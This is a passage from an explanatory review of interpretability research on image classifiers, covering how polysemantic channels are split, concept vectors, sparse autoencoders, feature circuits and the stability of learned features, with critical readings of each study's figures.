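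The cutoff of 0.5 was chosen using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Almost all pairs of classes that scored below 0.5 were far apart in WordNet, which suggests few of the selected channels were detecting one concept shared by two similar classes.

To split channel 1660, they insert an extra layer just before the one that contains it. The extra layer copies every other channel unchanged and replaces channel 1660 with three new ones. Suppose we divide the channel's inputs into those that matter mainly for clocks, those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the rest. If these contribute K, F and S to the total, the new channels are

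clock channel = K + S
cauliflower channel = F + S
residual channel = S

The original value is K + F + S. Adding the clock and cauliflower channels would count S twice, so the network subtracts the residual channel:

(K + S) + (F + S) − S = K + F + S

For a photograph of a clock with K = 7, F = 0 and S = 1, the new channels have values of 8, 1 and 1, which combine to give the original 8.

A lower channel counts as mainly for cauliflowers if its average relevance for cauliflowers, multiplied by a factor ρ between 0 and 1, exceeds its average relevance for clocks. A program chooses the ρ that maximizes the contrast between the two new channels.

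The split doesn't change the values that later layers receive, so the network's predictions stay the same. It helps only people trying to understand the network. Any errors the mixing caused will remain, because the final layer still receives one number for both clocks and cauliflowers.

On new photographs of clocks, the clock channel closely followed the original channel, and the cauliflower channel barely responded. The reverse happened with cauliflowers. Synthetic images for the new channels also separated the concepts better, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel's image. Hesse and colleagues suggest that these patterns come from inputs the two channels still share.

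They then split every channel in the layer that met their definition. The average activations, as a percentage of the original channel's activation, were:

| Images shown | New channel for concept 1 | New channel for concept 2 | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Concept 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The new channels can exceed 100% because the other concept's inputs slightly lower the original activation, so removing those inputs raises it. By construction, the sum of the two new channels minus the residual should equal 100% in each row, but the averages give 105% and 104%. Hesse and colleagues do not comment on this discrepancy, which is small compared with the difference between the channels.

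The split is clean only for the two chosen classes. If channel 1660 also responded to brick walls, that response would pass through the shared inputs and appear in both new channels. Hesse and colleagues think repeated splitting could handle more concepts, but they have not tried it. Because the definition depends on class labels, the method can't find two concepts within one class. For the same reason, the researchers expect it to suit later layers best. They tested it only on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, and picked γ and the two relevance thresholds by hand.

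### From channels to concept vectors

If a concept is spread over many channels, splitting one channel isolates only that channel's part of the concept. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) uses a channel as a starting point for finding directions in the whole layer. The paper studies a late, 2,048-channel layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1.

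For each channel, one method takes the 100 most activating images and records the average activation of all 2,048 channels on each image. A program merges similar images into groups until the remaining groups are further apart than a set distance. It then regroups the images with K-means, removes outliers, and drops groups with fewer than five images. The average activations of a group, scaled to length 1, form its concept vector. To see what the vector represents, a person looks at the images whose activations extend furthest in that direction.

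The top images of channel 35 showed apples, sports and, in three cases, a net-like pattern. The program dropped the net images and produced one vector for apples and one for sports. After it removed the outliers, 52 of the 100 images remained, so the two vectors describe about half of the channel's strongest responses.

The number of concepts the program finds depends on the distance setting. One channel responded to underwater scenes. At one setting, the program divided these into general scenes and scuba divers, and at a higher setting it kept them together. The unit that Nguyen and colleagues could not classify in 2016 responded to a similar mixture of sea animals and divers. Concept vectors don't resolve such cases, since the researcher decides how fine the division should be. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that it may be better to think of concepts as varying continuously.

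This choice could also explain why O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the channels they analysed, while Dreyer and colleagues considered most of theirs fairly pure, though the two groups also studied different networks.

O'Mahony and colleagues tested their vectors on eight people, three of them experts. Participants had to pick out an image for one vector from among images for another, and all of them were right every time. They also agreed with 97% of the suggested labels, which is probably 31 of 32 answers, since each person judged four labels. The images for each vector clearly have something in common, but the task is easy when the odd image is, for example, an apple among football pitches, and the study did not compare the vectors with the original channels. A larger comparison of units and directions by Colin and colleagues in 2024 is stronger evidence that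 directions help.

### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors come from one channel at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions for a whole layer at once. It turns the layer's activations v into a list of feature activations φ(v), usually a longer one, and then tries to reconstruct v from that list:

φ(v) = ReLU(W_encᵀ(v − b))
v̂ = W_decᵀφ(v) + b

The weights W_enc and W_dec and the constants b come from training, and each row of W_dec is the direction for one feature. In the simplest version, training minimises

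L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖φ(v)‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. λ sets the strength of this penalty. Many newer versions, called TopK, drop the second term and keep only the K highest activations.

In the two-channel layer with cat = (1, 0), clock = (0, 1) and car = (1, 1), an autoencoder can usually separate the mixed concepts. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) and every feature direction is scaled to length 1. The autoencoder could reconstruct the activations with the cat and clock features at 1 each, for a total of 2, or with the car feature alone at about 1.41. It is trained to keep the total low, so it uses the car feature. This is usually right because cats and clocks rarely appear together. When they do, the autoencoder wrongly identifies a car, as the network's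 later layers would.

### More uniform features

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on five layers of a large CLIP vision transformer. They measured how alike the images are that activate a neuron or feature. For every pair of images n and m, they calculate the similarity sₙₘ of the images' DINOv2 embeddings and give the pair a weight rₙₘ, the product of the two activations after rescaling to between 0 and 1:

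score = Σ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ

(Their printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. A feature that fires on only a few images could then never score close to 1, as many of theirs do, so their program presumably divides by the weights.)

In every layer, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder had as many features as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. At equal size, about 90% of the features in the last layer scored higher than the original neurons. Having more features can't explain that improvement, so the pressure to use few features at once must account for at least part of it.

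However, neurons that are active all the time score lower, whatever their top images show. For example, a neuron might have a rescaled activation of 1 on parrots, which make up 1% of the dataset, and 0.5 on all other images. If any two parrot images have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have 0, the neuron scores about 0.0003. If it were inactive on the other images, it would score 0.8. In both cases, its top images would show only parrots. The low scores of the original neurons therefore don't show how mixed their top images are.

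A study with 71 people gives the score some support. Participants saw the 16 top images for each of two neurons and chose the set that looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority choice matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% for pairs with nearly equal scores to 94% for pairs with scores far apart. As in the tests of labels, participants did not have to predict what else would activate a neuron.

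Other studies asked people directly whether they could interpret the features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the study's own researchers and 16 non-experts rated features and neurons. The researchers did not know which images came from which. Both groups found features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some represented concepts such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a picture. Each may be a single concept, but people have trouble recognising it.

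Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had 38 volunteers rate the interpretability of features and channels on a five-point scale. The sample contained 200 autoencoder features and 60 channels from a similar network without an autoencoder. The volunteers found the features much more interpretable than the channels, in both early and late layers. Highlighting the pixels responsible for a feature also made it easier to interpret, especially for early features such as curves, which people could not always identify from whole images.

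These comparisons support the idea that mixing concepts makes channels hard to interpret, but they don't isolate mixing as the cause. Autoencoder features also fire less often than neurons, and a feature that fires on few images can be easier to describe even if the neuron it replaced had only one meaning.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder only approximates the activations it explains, which Hesse and colleagues give as a reason to prefer splitting channels. In Pach and colleagues' experiments, the reconstruction captured only 66.8% of the variance in the activations with 20 active features, and 74.9% with 50. Allowing only one active feature gave the most uniform features overall, and so the easiest to read, but captured just 31.3% of the variance.

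One reply is to keep the missing part in the explanation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trains autoencoders on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. It represents this total as a sum of features plus an error term, which appears in the explanation as a node of its own. The importance of the link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

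I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u − u′)

Here m is the score of the predicted class relative to the average class, and u′ is the median activation of u. A link is important if u is far from its median, d is sensitive to u, and the prediction is sensitive to d. A program picks the k most important features in the last layer, then the k features in the preceding layer that most affect them, and so on back to the first layer. The resulting circuit is a small part of the network meant to account for the prediction.

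To check it, the researchers remove everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the class score remains:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(everything) − m(nothing)]

They compared circuits of features with circuits of neurons on 1,500 images, averaging over different values of k. They also tested a correction for the noisy gradients of vision transformers:

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
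|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ordinary gradients | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Features did much better than neurons under both conditions, so a short explanation can cover more of a prediction if it uses features. Part of this advantage arises because autoencoders pack the information in each image patch into a few active features, so the top few features hold more of it than the top few neurons. This concentration is useful to a reader, but it doesn't show that each feature has one meaning, and a circuit can score well even if every label in it is wrong.

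The researchers also tested the links by removing a circuit's features from one layer, which reduced its features in later layers by about 54% on average. Random circuits showed reductions of between 31% and 36%, so a good part of this effect does not depend on having found the right links. The model also skips the attention modules, through which image patches exchange information, so it can show that one feature influences another but not how.

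FaCT, the model proposed by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, deals with the approximation by putting the autoencoder inside the classifier and passing only the reconstruction to the later layers. Whatever the reconstruction leaves out can't affect the prediction, so the explanation doesn't miss anything. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

FaCT also uses a special type of layer, called B-cos, which has no constant terms and whose output for any given image is a weighted sum of its inputs. A stack of such layers is again a weighted sum, so the score for a class is exactly the total of the features' contributions:

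class score = Σₖ contribution of feature k

In one example, a feature for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Deleting features in order of contribution lowered the score faster than deleting them in order of other importance measures.

These contributions are exact for FaCT but don't explain an ordinary ResNet, so anyone who wants them has to use FaCT instead. The features also still need names. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues labelled some of them with CLIP-Dissect and kept the best of the top three suggestions, a feature that seemed to respond to players' limbs got the label "flexible". In one early layer, a small set of features contributed to every decision, so a reader who learns that one of them contributed to "school bus" still knows little about why the network chose that class.

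### When a second run finds different concepts

If two autoencoders trained on the same activations find different features, an explanation depends partly on which one a researcher happened to use. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how often this happens. They trained the same autoencoder four times, changing only the random seed, and paired up the directions from different runs so that they matched as closely as possible:

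stability = average of cos(Dᵢ, D′ᵢ) over all pairs

Here Dᵢ is a direction from one run and D′ᵢ is its partner from another. Identical sets of directions score 1. On DINOv2, a TopK autoencoder scored only 0.54. Fel and colleagues take this to mean that, to a first approximation, half of the concepts stayed the same and half were new. But the average would also be 0.54 if every direction had turned by about 57 degrees, so we can't infer from it how many concepts stayed the same. In either case, explanations can change between runs. For the class "rabbit", the second most important concept in one run had no close counterpart in another.

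One solution is to build each of the autoencoder's directions from real activations. The method reduces the activations of the whole dataset to 32,000 typical examples and requires each direction to be a weighted average of them. This prevents the autoencoder from choosing directions unlike anything in the data, which can differ from run to run. A version called RA-SAE allows small departures from the average.

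They also tested whether autoencoders recover concepts known in advance. They made 12 sets of collages, each picture combining four objects from a list of 9 to 20, and trained autoencoders with exactly one feature per object on the list. They then measured how accurately the best single feature indicated whether each object was present. The results for DINOv2 include convex NMF, an older method for finding directions:

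| Method | Stability | Variance captured | Accuracy on collages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.54 | 89.5% | 81% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% | 76% |
| RA-SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% | 94% |

Most objects are absent from any one collage, so a feature that never fired would be right about 71% of the time if the list lengths were spread evenly from 9 to 20. The standard autoencoder's 81% is therefore not much better than a useless autoencoder would score at giving each object its own feature. This is a more serious problem than instability, because the right answer was known here and the autoencoder mostly failed to find it.

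Convex NMF was as stable as RA-SAE but did worst on the collages, so stability alone is not enough. RA-SAE did well on both stability and the collages, which answers the objection fairly convincingly. However, the published pseudocode starts the directions at the same typical examples whatever the random seed. If all four runs used the same list of examples, some of their agreement could come from this shared starting point. That would not explain RA-SAE's good results on the collages, but real photographs contain many more than 20 concepts, and nobody has a list of them.

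### Features of networks that have learned nothing

A randomly initialised network has learned no concepts, so a good test of learned concepts should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, argue that the usual automatic tests of autoencoder features in language models fail this check. The paper was earlier titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*.

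The same thing could happen with images. A filter with random weights still responds differently to a green photograph and a blue one, so an autoencoder trained on its outputs could develop a feature whose top images are all green. People would agree that the feature represents "green", and the label would fit the images, but the feature would reflect the photographs rather than anything the network had learned. La Rosa and colleagues got colour descriptions from untrained vision networks, which is a similar case.

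Pach and colleagues, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compare ratings of features with those of neurons or channels. These comparisons do not resolve this objection, because features could be more uniform than neurons in an untrained network too.

A better test is to change a feature and watch the output, which shows whether the rest of the network uses it. Pach and colleagues connected their CLIP autoencoder to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and raised one feature at a time. When they raised a "pencil" feature and asked for a love poem, the poem gradually became about pencils. In a larger test with 1,000 features and a blank white image, they asked for a one-word description and compared the word with the images that most strongly activated the feature. The average CLIP similarity rose from 0.212 to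 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283. On average, then, raising a feature moved the answer towards what those images showed.

This is good evidence that many of the features have a meaningful effect on the rest of the model, although such large changes may not reflect what the features do at their normal levels. It also doesn't make the automatic scores more reliable, and new work such as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is still examining whether autoencoders beat random baselines.

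### Understanding a whole prediction

People in these experiments judged one feature at a time or compared two sets of images. None of the experiments tested whether an explanation built from separated concepts helped people understand a prediction better than one built from the original channels. Chain-of-Explanation's raters scored whole explanations, but the channels in them had not been separated.

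Existing examples suggest that separating the concepts could help. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a basketball photograph that FaCT had classified as volleyball. An ordinary heat map did not show why, but the features did. Those for balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs supported both classes, while one feature supported only basketball and another only volleyball. A reader can see which evidence the two classes share and how much each piece contributed.

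*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives a longer account of how a network recognised a Granny Smith apple. Features for green dominated the early layers, features for round shapes appeared in the middle, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths dominated the last few. This account is easy to follow, but a circuit with three features in each layer has around 30 labels. As with explanation chains, the chance of an error grows with the number of labels. If each label is 95% accurate and errors are independent, only about one circuit in five would have every label right. Separation makes each label more reliable, but a longer explanation can offset much of that gain.

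The same researchers also used their circuits to find features that mislead a network. Photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and in one circuit a graffiti feature fed directly into the "freight car" feature. The researchers removed such misleading features in seven classes and tested how well the network could tell pictures containing only the misleading thing from pictures of the real class. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. A method that analyses all the training images of a class reached 0.917.

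To do this, the researchers had to read a whole circuit and pick out the feature that didn't belong. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether people can use separated concepts to understand a prediction. However, the researchers built the method themselves and chose classes in which earlier work had already found misleading features. They also did not report looking for the graffiti in a circuit made of neurons, so we don't know how much the separation helped them.
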